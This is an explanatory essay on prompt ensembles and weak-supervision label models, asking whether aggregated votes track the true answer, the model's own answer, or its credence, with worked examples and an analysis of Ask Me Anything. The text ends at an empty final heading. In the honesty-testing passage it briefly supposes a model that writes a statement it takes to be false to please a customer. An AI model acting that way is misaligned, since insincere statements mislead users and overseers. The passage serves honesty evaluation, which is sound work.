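# Do prompt ensembles estimate the true answer or the model's credence?

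## Two things an aggregate of prompts might estimate

A large language model writes text in reply to a *prompt*, the question or instruction that a user gives it. Two wordings that a reader would consider equivalent can get opposite answers from the same model. A common remedy is a *prompt ensemble*, in which the user asks the same question in several wordings and combines the replies. Some researchers use ensembles to find the correct answer, treating each wording as a fallible source for it. Others use them to find out what the model believes, whether or not it is true. The arithmetic can be the same for both, so it is easy to mistake a result about the truth for a result about the model.

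A model's judgments can depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had five models judge pieces of text under five wordings of each instruction. For replies in a dialogue, the models judged whether the reply was understandable under one wording, and whether it was clear and easy to comprehend under another. Agreement between the wordings of that instruction averaged 0.31 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Across the study's tasks, agreement was 0.89 between repeated runs of an unchanged prompt and about 0.80 for human annotators who worked from the reworded instructions.

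### Four votes for yes and one for no

Suppose someone uses five prompts to ask a model whether the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. One prompt uses those words, another asks whether an astronaut on the Moon could see the Wall without a telescope, a third asks whether the claim is true or false, and two more rearrange the sentence. The model answers that the Wall is visible for four of the prompts and that it isn't for the other.

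Each of these replies is a *vote*, the answer a model gives to one question under one prompt. An *aggregate* combines several votes into a single answer or probability. Here, majority rule gives the answer "yes", and the share of yes votes gives the probability 0.8.

Statisticians call the quantity that an estimate is meant to capture the *estimand*. *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), an article on method in sociology, argues that every quantitative study should name its estimand in terms that make sense outside any statistical model. This advice fits prompt ensembles well, because the formula for a majority vote doesn't specify what a majority "yes" is evidence about. Of the three candidate estimands, one is a fact about the world and two are facts about the model.

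The fact about the world is the *true label* Y, the correct answer to the question. In the Great Wall example, Y is "no", so the aggregate is wrong. *Accuracy* is the share of questions on which an answer matches Y. In practice, researchers use a benchmark's reference answer as an imperfect substitute for Y. A benchmark is a published set of test questions with answers. Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, judged that a third of the questions they sampled from one popular yes/no benchmark were ambiguous, and warn that a human reader would not always agree with the reference answers in their data.

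The aggregate might instead estimate *the model's own answer*, written B, which is the answer the model leans to apart from the effects of particular wordings. On this reading, the model takes the Wall to be visible from the Moon, four prompts elicited that opinion, and something in the phrasing of the fifth changed the reply to "no". The aggregate "yes" then matches B, even though the Wall is not visible from the Moon. B is harder to define than the true label Y, which doesn't depend on how the prompts are worded. Five other wordings might have split three to two for "no", so anyone who estimates B has to say which range of wordings the model's leaning is supposed to hold over.

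The remaining candidate is the model's *credence*, which Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe as a degree of confidence in a proposition. It ranges from 0 to 1, and rounding it to a yes or a no gives B. A model with credence 0.6 that the Wall is visible and a model with credence 0.99 both lean to "yes", so they have the same B. But only the second should take a bet that wins one dollar if the claim is true and loses three if it is false, since that bet is worth taking only above a credence of 0.75. A yes/no question hides this difference, because if each model answers "yes" whenever its credence is above one half, both can produce five yes votes out of five.

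For the same reason, the 0.8 in the example can't simply be read as the model's credence. Keeling and Street discuss a common practice of estimating a model's confidence from how often it gives the same answer. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 trials out of 100, the experimenter takes its confidence to be about 95%. They object that this share depends on settings the user chooses, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. At a low enough temperature, almost any model looks certain. They think neutral settings can remove that distortion, but they find no account of why the share of answers should track a credence. Their case concerns one prompt asked many times, and with five different prompts the share also depends on who wrote them.

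Language models may not have beliefs to estimate. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that they have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, take a more practical approach. They infer a number between 0 and 1 from a model's replies to many prompts and test how well it predicts the model's other replies. This number is a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that researchers posit to explain what they observe. B and Y can both serve as latent variables too, since either would explain why four out of five prompts agreed.

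### Where truth and belief part

When the model gets a question right, Y and B are the same answer, so we can't tell from that question which one the votes track. If the model leaned to "no" about the Great Wall, for example, a majority of "no" would match both. Y and B differ only when the model is wrong. If it leans to "yes", adding twenty more wordings may settle the vote more firmly on "yes", which improves the estimate of B but not of Y.

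Which of the two matters depends on the task. Someone who needs labels for ten thousand sentences to train a classifier wants Y. If the model is confidently wrong about a sentence, the resulting label is a defect in the data, and an aggregation method would ideally correct the model's answer or at least flag it.

Someone who tests a model for honesty needs B instead, even when B is wrong. Suppose a model writes in a travel brochure that the Wall can be seen from the Moon. This is an honest mistake if the model's own answer to the question is "yes", but a statement it takes to be false if its own answer is "no". Y is "no" in both cases, so the tester can't use it to tell them apart. Using Y in place of B would also miss the insincerity of a model that leans to "yes" but writes "no" to please a sceptical customer, because what it wrote is true. The tester therefore has to record mistaken beliefs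 as carefully as correct ones, which is why *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) scores honesty by comparing statements with beliefs and accuracy by comparing beliefs with the truth.

The same separation matters for decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a decision maker can hold inaccurate beliefs in good faith, and its notation separates the agent's subjective probability from the correct one. Its example is a medical system that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The system may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat extra questions as a burden on the patient. These faults need different fixes, and a developer who knows only how often the diagnosis was right can't tell which fix to use. B would also be too coarse here, because a system that leans to the right diagnosis with probability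 0.6 has good reason to ask more questions, while one at 0.99 has much less.

### Weak supervision and its hidden true label

The practice of treating prompts as evidence about Y comes from *weak supervision*, a branch of machine learning for when labeled data is scarce. Classifiers usually learn from examples labeled by hand, but expert labels are expensive, so weak supervision uses many cheap, error-prone labelers instead. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa et al., 2016) gives the example of labeling sentences that mention a gene and a disease by whether the gene causes the disease. One labeler looks the pair up in an existing database, which is fairly reliable but covers few sentences. Another applies a rule of thumb to the text, which covers many more sentences but errs more often. A third combines the two methods. The labelers overlap and contradict one another, each may abstain, and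 the correct labels are unknown.

A *label model* is a statistical model that resolves the contradictions by estimating each item's hidden label and each labeler's accuracy together, from the votes alone. Roughly, a labeler that keeps agreeing with the others gets more weight, and the reweighted votes give better guesses at the labels. (The next section gives a numerical example.) In its simplest form, the method assumes *conditional independence*, meaning that once the true label is fixed, one labeler's vote carries no information about another's. The alternative is *external calibration*, in which someone measures the labelers' error rates on items whose true labels are known. This requires some hand labeling, which weak supervision is meant to avoid.

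The idea began in medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to estimate the error rates of observers whose reports went into patient records when the patients' true responses were unavailable. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the true responses and re-estimating the error rates. Researchers later applied the model to crowdsourcing, where many paid workers each label a few items. *Data Programming* applied it to a small number of short programs that each label much of the data, and let users declare which programs depend on one another. A year later, *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned the method into a working system. It models the true class of each item as a latent variable and trains a classifier on the resulting probabilities. On average, these classifiers came within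 3.6% of the performance of ones trained on large hand-labeled sets. Later work used prompts as the labelers. *Language Models in the Loop* (Smith, Fries and colleagues, 2022) fed a model's replies to several prompts into Snorkel to create training data, while *Ask Me Anything* (Arora, Narayan and colleagues, 2022) used weak supervision to combine the replies directly into a final answer.

Throughout this work, the hidden variable kept its original meaning. The manual for Stan, a programming language for statistics, notes in *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models* that a single table of ratings can be used to estimate how common a disease is, how accurate a test is, or whether a particular patient is ill. All three refer to the patient's real condition. The manual doesn't list a rater's private opinion, and there is little reason to estimate one from a panel of separate raters. Five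 doctors who examine one patient have five opinions, and the obvious thing their verdicts share is the patient. The same holds for recent work that pools different language models. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each question has a hidden true answer and estimates the reliability of nine small models from their unlabeled answers. The pooled answers were right on 76.9% of 1,560 questions, 2.0 percentage points more than the best single model.

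Giving one model five prompts is more like asking one doctor about a patient in five different ways. The answers all concern the same patient and come from the same doctor. If four of them agree, the reason might be the patient's condition or the doctor's settled opinion. Calling the hidden variable the "true class" does not establish which.

### What the gains leave open

Combining prompts often raises accuracy. The *aggregation gain* is the accuracy of the aggregate minus the average accuracy of its prompts. Rosales and Miret had a model write three interpretations of each yes/no question, then took the majority of a single model's answers to them. They tested six GPT and Llama models on three benchmarks, and their figures show a positive gain in 15 of the 18 combinations. On BoolQ, for example, GPT-4 averaged 73.6% over the three interpretations, and the majority answer scored 77.9%. But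 an aggregate with a positive gain can still be less accurate than one good prompt. GPT-4 scored 80.4% on BoolQ when it answered the original question directly, and the majority beat the direct answer in only nine of the 18 combinations.

Some of the gain in that experiment may also come from getting a yes or no on more questions. On two of the benchmarks, Llama 2 scored below 10% on every interpretation, far below chance, which suggests that most of its replies contained no usable answer. The majority vote scored 53.8% on one of these benchmarks, probably more because it extracted answers than because it corrected wrong ones.

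Cleaner evidence comes from checking mathematical proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares twelve prompts, aimed at different aspects of a proof's correctness, with the best single prompt repeated twelve times. The twelve different prompts had higher balanced accuracy, which gives correct and faulty proofs equal weight, even though the repeated prompt's voting threshold was chosen after the fact to maximize its score. Merging all twelve into one long prompt worked little better than the basic prompt.

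This gain does not always appear: in competition mathematics, *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that assigning different reasoning strategies to different attempts did not help. The paper starts from the premise that attempts by one model tend to share mistakes. If the average correlation between errors is 0.3, eight attempts carry about as much information as 2.6 independent ones. No change to the prompts moved the score by more than two points, while replacing the smaller of two models with the larger moved it by eight.

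All of these scores compare answers with Y. None of the experiments had a separate record of the model's beliefs to check the aggregate against. So when an aggregate is more accurate than the prompts it combines, what can we infer from the improvement about the model's own answer or its credence?

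## A worked example in which the model is wrong on one question in five

Suppose a language model answers a large set of yes/no questions, and the true answer Y is "yes" for half of them. The model's own answer B is right on 80% of the questions. Each prompt returns B with probability 0.9 and the opposite answer otherwise, and prompts differ from B independently of one another. B is hidden in a real experiment, but here we know it, so we can compare a label model's estimates with both B and Y.

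### Accuracy from agreement alone

The simplest label model codes "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1. It assumes that the two labels are equally common, that each voter's accuracy is the same on every question, and that votes are conditionally independent given a hidden label L. For now, L could be either Y or B.

Multiply voter 1's vote by L. The product is +1 when the vote matches L and −1 when it doesn't, so its average over many questions is a₁ = 2 · accuracy − 1. A voter who flips coins has a₁ = 0 and a perfect one has a₁ = 1. Nobody can compute this average directly, because L is hidden. But Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, use the fact that L² is always 1. The product of two votes therefore equals the product of (vote 1 × L) and (vote 2 × L), and under conditional independence its average is

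E₁₂ = a₁a₂.

E₁₂ needs no correct answers, since it is just twice the rate at which voters 1 and 2 agree, minus 1. A third voter adds E₁₃ = a₁a₃ and E₂₃ = a₂a₃. Multiplying E₁₂ by E₁₃ and dividing by E₂₃ cancels everything except a₁², so

a₁ = √(E₁₂ · E₁₃ / E₂₃).

For example, suppose voters 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, voters 1 and 3 agree 66% of the time, and voters 2 and 3 agree 62% of the time. The average products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula gives a₁ = 0.8, or an accuracy of 90%, and the matching formulas for the other two voters give 80% and 70%. The square root could also be negative, because three voters who are wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time would agree just as often. Fu and colleagues settle the sign by assuming that voters are better than random on average. With more than three voters, they repeat the calculation for every triplet and take the mean or median.

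The accuracies then become weights. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give the rule for independent votes. When a voter's accuracy p is the same for both labels, each vote adds ln(p/(1−p)) to the log-odds of the answer it supports (the logarithm of that answer's probability divided by the other answer's probability). The three voters above get weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. If voter 1 answers "yes" and the other two answer "no", the label model still gives "yes" a probability of 49%. If only voter 2 disagrees, the label model gives the other two voters' answer a probability of 84%.

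Dawid and Skene fit a more general version of this model, which allows any number of classes and gives each voter a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often that voter gives each answer for each true class. Their algorithm, *expectation-maximization*, can start by using the majority votes as provisional labels and counting each voter's errors against them. For each possible label on a question, it then multiplies how common the label is by the chance that these voters, with these error rates, would have cast these votes if the label were correct. This gives every question a probability for each label. The algorithm recounts the errors using those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene described it as slow but sure. Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, warn that the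 quality of the solution depends critically on the starting point.

Dawid and Skene interpret L as the truth. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) apply this interpretation to prompts in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, a guide to labeling business texts with language models. They treat each prompt variant as a rater with its own confusion matrix and still call the hidden variable the "true label". They recommend the method when there are at least three raters and agreement between them is modest.

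### Fitting the label model to prompts that share an answer

For the model that is wrong on one question in five, two prompts agree when both return B (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both slip (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so they agree on 82% of questions. Every E is then 0.64, every a is 0.8, and the fitted accuracy of each prompt is 0.90. Expectation-maximization would converge to the same figure, given enough questions and a sensible starting point.

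The real accuracy is 0.74, 16 points below the fitted value. A prompt gives the true answer when B is right and the prompt returns it (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), or when B is wrong and a slip happens to correct it (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02).

The algebra is correct. Each prompt matches B 90% of the time, and the equations recover B because they find whichever hidden label makes the votes independent. The votes are not independent given Y. If one prompt gives a false answer, another does too 65% of the time, whereas independence given Y would make it 26%. Arora and colleagues measured overlapping errors in real prompts too. For medical tests, where the same three-way calculation is common, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) concludes that the estimates have no basis once conditional independence fails.

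The difference between the two hidden labels matters more as the number of prompts grows. A majority of three matches B with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972, so its accuracy is 0.972 × 0.8 + 0.028 × 0.2 = 0.783. The last column below is for voters who are also right 74% of the time but vote independently given Y.

| Prompts in the majority | Matches B | Accuracy when the votes share B | Accuracy when votes of the same quality are independent given Y |
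|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.783 | 0.832 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.795 | 0.886 |
| 21 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.991 |

The last column illustrates Condorcet's jury theorem: if independent voters are each right more than half the time, the majority of a large enough group is almost certainly right. The column for shared B stops at 0.80. A better way of combining the votes wouldn't raise that limit, because the votes carry information about Y only through B.

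Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, proved a general result of this kind about courtrooms. In their model, jurors don't observe the crime but all see the same evidence, which can mislead, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto the scene. Each juror has a better than even chance of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would, and the jurors' misreadings are independent. As the jury grows, the majority's chance of matching the ideal reading approaches certainty, but its chance of matching the facts approaches only the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. Earlier work had mostly found that moderate dependence between jurors slows the approach to certainty, whereas here the limit itself changes. In the version published in 2004, Dietrich and List explain that Condorcet's theorem requires the facts of the case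 to be the latest common cause of all the votes, while in a courtroom that cause is the evidence. When five prompts are put to one model, B corresponds to the ideal reading.

### Certainty about the wrong variable

When all three prompts give the same answer, the label model computes 0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.1³) and reports a probability of 99.9%. This is its *posterior*, the probability of the hidden label given the votes. But the shared answer is true only 79.9% of the time. It matches B 99.9% of the time, so the posterior is correct as a statement about B.

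A natural repair is external calibration, which here means measuring each prompt's accuracy on labeled questions and putting the result, 0.74, into the formula in place of 0.90. The posterior after three identical votes drops to 95.8%, still 16 points too high, because the formula still treats the votes as independent evidence about Y. Balasubramanian and colleagues give a more extreme example with three annotators. Two share training data and prompt templates and so tend to agree, while the third tends to differ from both. For one pattern of votes, the independence formula gives a probability of 0.968 to a label whose real probability is 0.038, even though it uses the correct error rates for each annotator.

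In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) proved that an aggregator's posterior is calibrated if the votes come from the process the aggregator assumes, so that answers given probability 0.8 are right 80% of the time. They also looked for overconfidence in real data. Across 39 sets of human labels, Dawid-Skene posteriors were too high on average and majority vote shares were too low. When eleven language models judged whether one text follows from another, on 800 pairs, the typical gap between probability and accuracy was 8.9 percentage points for Dawid-Skene and 1.5 for the vote share. For human judgments of the same pairs, the gap was 6.8 points for Dawid-Skene and 16.9 for the vote share. These voters were different models or different people, who have less in common than several prompts for one model, so the gaps are at best a rough guide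 to how miscalibrated a prompt ensemble would be.

### An independence check that passes

Jaffe and colleagues devised a test for dependence that needs no labeled data. They allow for a layer of hidden variables between the true label and the votes, and compare each hidden variable to an unobserved teacher whose pupils repeat the lesson with errors. In this example, B is the teacher and the prompts are the pupils.

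The test needs a fourth voter. If all four votes are independent given a single hidden label, then E₁₂ · E₃₄ and E₁₄ · E₂₃ both equal a₁a₂a₃a₄, so a difference between them indicates dependence. (Jaffe and colleagues use covariances, which are the same when the labels are balanced.) In the example, both products are 0.64 × 0.64. The products are also equal if the prompts differ in quality. Suppose they match B 95%, 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, so the a's are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Then E₁₂ · E₃₄ = 0.72 × 0.24 and E₁₄ · E₂₃ = 0.36 × 0.48, both 0.1728. The votes are strongly dependent given Y, but the test can't detect this because B accounts for all of the dependence.

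The check can fail if two of the prompts go instead to a second, equally accurate language model whose errors are independent of the first's. Two prompts to the same model still have an average product of 0.64, but a pair that spans the two models has 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.23. If voters 1 and 2 come from one model and voters 3 and 4 from the other, the two products that the check compares are 0.41 and 0.05, so it fails. Jaffe and colleagues had this sort of mixture in mind, since they wanted to find groups of related classifiers among more than 100 entries to a competition on detecting DNA mutations. When every voter belongs to one group, as in an ensemble of prompts for one model, we can't tell from the votes alone whether the group's hidden variable is the truth or a proxy for it.

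### What a better estimate of B is worth

The example generalizes to a short formula. Let r be the probability that B equals Y, and let q be the rate at which some answer matches B. The answer can come from one prompt or from an aggregate. Assume symmetric errors, meaning that q is the same whether B is right or wrong. The answer is then true if it matches a correct B or departs from a false one:

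accuracy = qr + (1 − q)(1 − r) = (1 − r) + (2r − 1)q.

Now compare an aggregate with the prompts that went into it. The term 1 − r is the same for both and drops out of the difference, so

aggregation gain = (2r − 1) × (gain in q).

With r = 0.8 and three prompts, q rises from 0.900 to 0.972, and accuracy rises by 0.6 × 0.072, or 4.3 points. The same improvement in q leaves accuracy unchanged when r is one half and lowers it when r is below that. If the model is right on only 30% of some set of questions, a single prompt scores 0.340, a majority of three 0.311 and a majority of five 0.303. In each case the ensemble reduces the effects of wording and gets closer to B, but this improves accuracy on Y only if the model is right more than half the time.

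So a positive aggregation gain doesn't require the votes to be independent evidence about the truth. An aggregate that estimates only B will produce a gain on any set of questions where the model is right more than half the time, as it is on most benchmarks people run ensembles on.

The formula also explains how ensembles can become much more consistent without becoming much more accurate. In the example, two single prompts agree on 82% of questions, two separate majorities of three prompts on 95%, and two majorities of five on 98%, whatever the value of r. Liu (2026) found a similar pattern in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, where GPT-4o mini sorted questions by the kind of answer they call for. Pairs of single prompts agreed 71% of the time and pairs of ten-prompt majorities 95%, while accuracy rose by about 9%. Some of that agreement comes from shared prompts, since Liu had only 20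 and two sets of ten usually overlap. Liu cautions that majority voting need not improve correctness and can reinforce a wrong answer if the model leans towards it.

The ceiling in the table depends on a strong assumption, that errors are symmetric. A model's answers may well vary more across prompts when it is wrong. Suppose prompts return B 95% of the time when B is true but only 70% of the time when B is false, which still averages out at 90%. A single prompt now scores 0.82, because slips correct the model's mistakes more often than they spoil its right answers. A majority of three scores 0.837 and a majority of five 0.832, and with more prompts the score falls towards 0.80. Whether a study found a gain or a loss over a single prompt would therefore depend on whether it used three prompts or a hundred.

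### Observations that could separate the readings

A small set of labeled questions can distinguish votes that share B from votes that are independent given Y. In this example, the simplest test is to compare the label model's fitted accuracy with the accuracy measured on the labeled questions. If the votes were independent given Y, the two would agree apart from sampling error. Here the fitted accuracy is 0.90 and the true accuracy is 0.74. With a hundred labeled questions, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 4 points, so a 16-point gap would be hard to miss.

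A researcher can also use the size of the gap to work out how often B is right without ever seeing B. On the scale of 2 · accuracy − 1, the measured value is the fitted value multiplied by 2r − 1, where r is the fraction of questions on which B is right. Here 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.6, so r = 0.8.

A second sign of a shared intermediary is an accuracy curve that flattens well below 1. With 21 prompts, the example gives an accuracy of 0.80 if the votes share B and 0.99 if they are independent given Y. The curve needs enough prompts to show this difference, since with three prompts the accuracies are 0.783 and 0.832.

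We can also check whether voting raises or lowers accuracy on questions that the model usually gets wrong. To find them, we ask each question under three prompts and keep those where all three answers are false. We then ask those questions under fresh prompts, because reusing the old ones would guarantee bad scores. In the example, a fresh prompt is right on 10% of these questions, and a majority of three fresh prompts is right on 3%. If votes were independent given Y and each had an accuracy of 0.74 on every question, the earlier failures would be bad luck, so a fresh prompt would again score 74% and a majority of three would score 83%.

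None of these tests proves that the shared intermediary is the model's own answer. A trick phrase in every version of the question could have the same effect, and so could a faulty answer key. If the prompts tracked the truth with accuracy 0.9 and the benchmark's reference answers were wrong on one question in five, the measured accuracies would be 0.740, 0.783 and 0.795, exactly as in the example. This is plausible, given the ambiguous benchmark questions that Rosales and Miret found.

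*JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels with a panel of human or language-model judges, starts from the premise that agreement can reflect a correct label or a persistent bias the judges share. It tracks the probability of each and updates both as further judgments come in, so it need not count every extra vote as further proof that the label is correct.

### Posterior, vote share and credence

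Even if the hidden label is B, a label model's probability isn't the language model's credence. B is either yes or no, and the label model's posterior measures how strongly the votes support each answer. It represents the degree of belief about B of whoever aggregates the votes.

The share of prompts that return "yes" can be far from the model's credence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that the answer to a question is "yes". The odds are 1.5 to 1, and the log-odds are ln 1.5 = 0.405. Suppose also that each prompt's wording shifts the log-odds by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution centered on zero, and that the model gives whichever answer is then more likely. It answers "no" only when the shift is below −0.405. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.5, that threshold is 0.81 standard deviations below the mean, and 79% of prompts return "yes". If wording has less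 influence and the standard deviation is 0.2, 98% do, although the credence is still 0.6.

Different credences can also produce the same yes share. A credence of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 2.7 gives a share of 79%, and so does a credence of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The share depends on the ratio of log-odds to noise, so you can't work out either quantity from yes/no votes on one question unless you know the other. Adding prompts makes the estimate of the share more precise but doesn't bring the share closer to the credence.

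Suppose the label model has fitted an accuracy of 0.79 to each prompt. After five votes that split four to one for "yes", its posterior for "yes" is 98.2%. After twenty votes that split sixteen to four, the odds are about eight million to one. As prompts accumulate, the posterior goes to 0 or 1 for almost any question on which the model leans at all, because there is less and less doubt about which way it leans. The model's credence stays at 0.6, which is too low to justify the earlier bet, since that bet is worth taking only above a credence of 0.75. Someone who used the vote share or the posterior as the credence would accept it.

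## Ask Me Anything: votes on the true label

Ask Me Anything (AMA), introduced by Arora and colleagues in 2022, was the first method to use weak supervision on prompts at answering time, with no further training. They tested it mainly on GPT-J, an open model about a thirtieth the size of GPT-3, so the scores are out of date. The method is still worth studying because its target is explicitly the true label and because the experiments let us separate the effect of rewording a prompt from the effect of combining several.

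### From one claim to several votes

One of the test tasks, Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), is to judge whether a passage supports a claim. Suppose that in the passage John invites Mark to watch *Jurassic Park* with his family at the theater, and the claim is that John went to the park. With an ordinary prompt, the model sees both and answers "True" or "False". AMA uses two prompts instead. The first contains a few examples of statements turned into questions, and the model turns the claim into "Did John go to the park?" The second contains a few examples of questions with their answers, and the model answers the new question from the passage. A "no" counts as a vote for "false".

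The two steps together form a *prompt chain*. Arora and colleagues wrote three to six chains for each task, varying the sample questions and the style of question. A different chain might ask "Where did John go?", which elicits evidence instead of a judgment. If the answer isn't one of the permitted labels, another prompt converts it to one. For example, when the model described a document as a "journal", this prompt assigned it to the category "written work".

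Arora and colleagues rewrote the tasks to make them more like GPT-J's training text. In a 2% sample of that text, they counted about 640,000 matches for open-ended questions (who, what, where) and 222 for instructions such as "true or false?". On three tasks, switching from the restrictive format to open-ended questions raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 41.7% to 71.5% before any votes were combined.

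### Finding dependent prompts without labels

AMA then runs every chain on the test questions and 1,000 training questions, without using any of their labels. It estimates which chains duplicate each other and how accurate each chain is from the resulting votes.

It finds the duplicates from the *covariance matrix*, a table of how strongly each pair of variables moves together. Imagine for now that this table includes the hidden label as well as the votes. In the inverse of the matrix, an entry of zero means that two variables are conditionally independent given all the others. Suppose four prompts each match the hidden label 90% of the time. Prompts 1 and 2 are near-copies and agree on 92% of questions, while every other pair agrees on 82%, as independent slips would produce. With votes coded +1 and −1 and the labels balanced, the inverse has an entry of −2.23 for prompts 1 and 2 and zeros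 for the other five pairs of prompts. The dependency graph therefore gets one edge, between prompts 1 and 2. (The main text of the paper defines an edge the wrong way round, as a link between prompts that are conditionally independent. The appendix gives the correct definition.)

The real table doesn't include the hidden label, and inverting the covariances of the votes alone leaves no zeros. The entry is −2.53 for prompts 1 and 2, −0.72 for prompts 3 and 4, and −0.46 for each mixed pair. If prompts 1 and 2 are each assigned the value 0.55 and prompts 3 and 4 the value 0.85, the negative product of each pair's values matches every entry except the first, which is lower by the same 2.23 as before. AMA uses an algorithm by Varma and colleagues that splits the matrix this way, into a product pattern due to the hidden label and a remainder of mostly zeros that shows the direct links.

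Like the four-voter check, this step can't detect a B that all the prompts share, because its effect fits the product pattern. An edge can only show what two particular prompts share beyond what they share with the rest. AMA also keeps at most one edge per task, the one with the largest entry, and drops that edge too if the remainder is too dense to interpret.

AMA next estimates each chain's accuracy. Each zero in the full inverse gives an equation involving the unknown covariances between the votes and the hidden label. AMA solves these equations to get the accuracies, much as the triplet formula gets them from the agreement rates of three voters. For each question, it then computes the probability of every label given the votes and returns the most likely one.

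### What the votes are supposed to measure

Some of the information has to come from outside the votes. People supply the list of permitted labels and the sample questions in the prompts, and Arora and colleagues used labeled benchmarks to find that open-ended questions work better. Their theoretical analysis also assumes that the two labels are equally common.

The assumption that prompts beat chance matters most because, as with the triplet formula, the votes alone can't show whether most of them are right. Arora and colleagues state that majority voting relies on this assumption, and it failed in one of their own experiments. On the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), which asks what a pronoun refers to, three ordinary prompts averaged 46.2% accuracy. Combining their answers by either majority vote or weak supervision lowered accuracy to 38.5%.

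The hidden variable is supposed to be Y. Arora and colleagues describe the replies as "noisy votes for the input's true label", and their main diagnostic is the conditional entropy H(Y | prediction), the uncertainty about the true label that remains once the prediction is known. For a yes/no question with balanced labels, this is 1 bit if the prediction is worthless and 0 if it is always right. A prediction that is right 75% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions, leaves 0.81 bits. They split the entropy into two parts:

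H(Y | prediction) = H(Y | all votes) + [H(Y | prediction) − H(Y | all votes)].

The first part depends on the prompts, and the second is the information lost by reducing several votes to one answer. On RTE, their sum fell as the number of chains increased.

By this measure, if the model is wrong on one question in five, any number of prompts leaves at least 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the true label Y, even though the uncertainty about the model's opinion B goes to zero. A label model's own probabilities would not show this difference. After three votes, they imply that 0.14 bits remain, but the real figure for Y is 0.75. The measure is therefore informative about the truth only if someone computes it from reference labels.

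### Rewording and combining

The paper's headline result is an average improvement of 10.2 percentage points over ordinary prompts, across several families of models. This figure compares the accuracy of ordinary prompts with the average accuracy of the individual chains before any votes are combined, so it measures only the effect of rewording the prompts.

The results for GPT-J on single tasks show both steps. The ordinary prompts here contain three solved examples.

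| Task | Ordinary prompt | Average chain | Combined chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommitmentBank (does a passage support a claim?) | 25.0 | 83.3 | 83.9 |
| WSC (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 36.5 | 74.7 | 77.9 |
| RTE (does a passage support a claim?) | 58.8 | 61.7 | 75.1 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 66.5 | 64.9 | 67.2 |
| AG News (topic of a news item) | 74.5 | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| COPA (cause or effect of an event) | 77.0 | 58.2 | 84.0 |
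| WebQuestions (facts from memory) | 29.1 | 44.2 | 44.1 |
| Natural Questions (facts from memory) | 13.7 | 19.7 | 19.6 |

Averaged over all 20 tasks, rewording added 11.4 points and combining added another 4.1. The 4.1 figure is inflated because a chain can abstain, which lowers its average. Arora and colleagues name COPA and a story-completion task as affected. Without those two, combining added 2.5 points.

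RTE is the main exception, since rewording helped little there and combining the votes helped a lot. Neither step is generally enough by itself. When Arora and colleagues applied weak supervision to three ordinary prompts without rewording them, GPT-J scored 54.2% on RTE and 50.0% on CommitmentBank.

Rosales and Miret's results also separate the effect of rewording from the effect of voting. GPT-3.5 scored 54.9% on BoolQ when asked directly and 75.2%, 65.3% and 60.1% under three interpretations of the questions, an average of 66.9%. The majority vote scored 72.6%. Rewording therefore added 12 points on average and voting added about 6 more, but the best single interpretation scored higher than the vote.

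Most of AMA's gain from combining answers didn't require weak supervision. Arora and colleagues report that weak supervision beat majority vote by up to 8.7 points and did no worse on 16 of 20 tasks. But on five of those 16, AMA used a majority vote, because weak supervision is hard to apply to free-text answers. On the other 15 tasks, weak supervision did better on six, tied on five and did worse on four, by at most a point.

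Ask Me Anything also reports that modeling dependencies helped on nine tasks, by 2.2 points on average and 9.6 at most. Both maximum gains come from RTE, though the detailed results show slightly larger gaps. On RTE, majority vote scored 66.0%, a label model that assumed independence scored 65.1%, and the full method scored 75.1%. On the other 14 tasks, the full method beat majority vote by only 0.4 points on average.

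A single edge could matter this much if two of the five RTE chains were near duplicates. A label model that ignores the overlap counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy and gives both too much weight. Weights based on accuracy over 1,000 labeled questions gave 71.4%, which suggests that the independent label model had weighted the chains poorly. But the RTE test set has only 277 questions, so the gap between 66.0% and 75.1% is about 25 questions.

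### What each reading predicts

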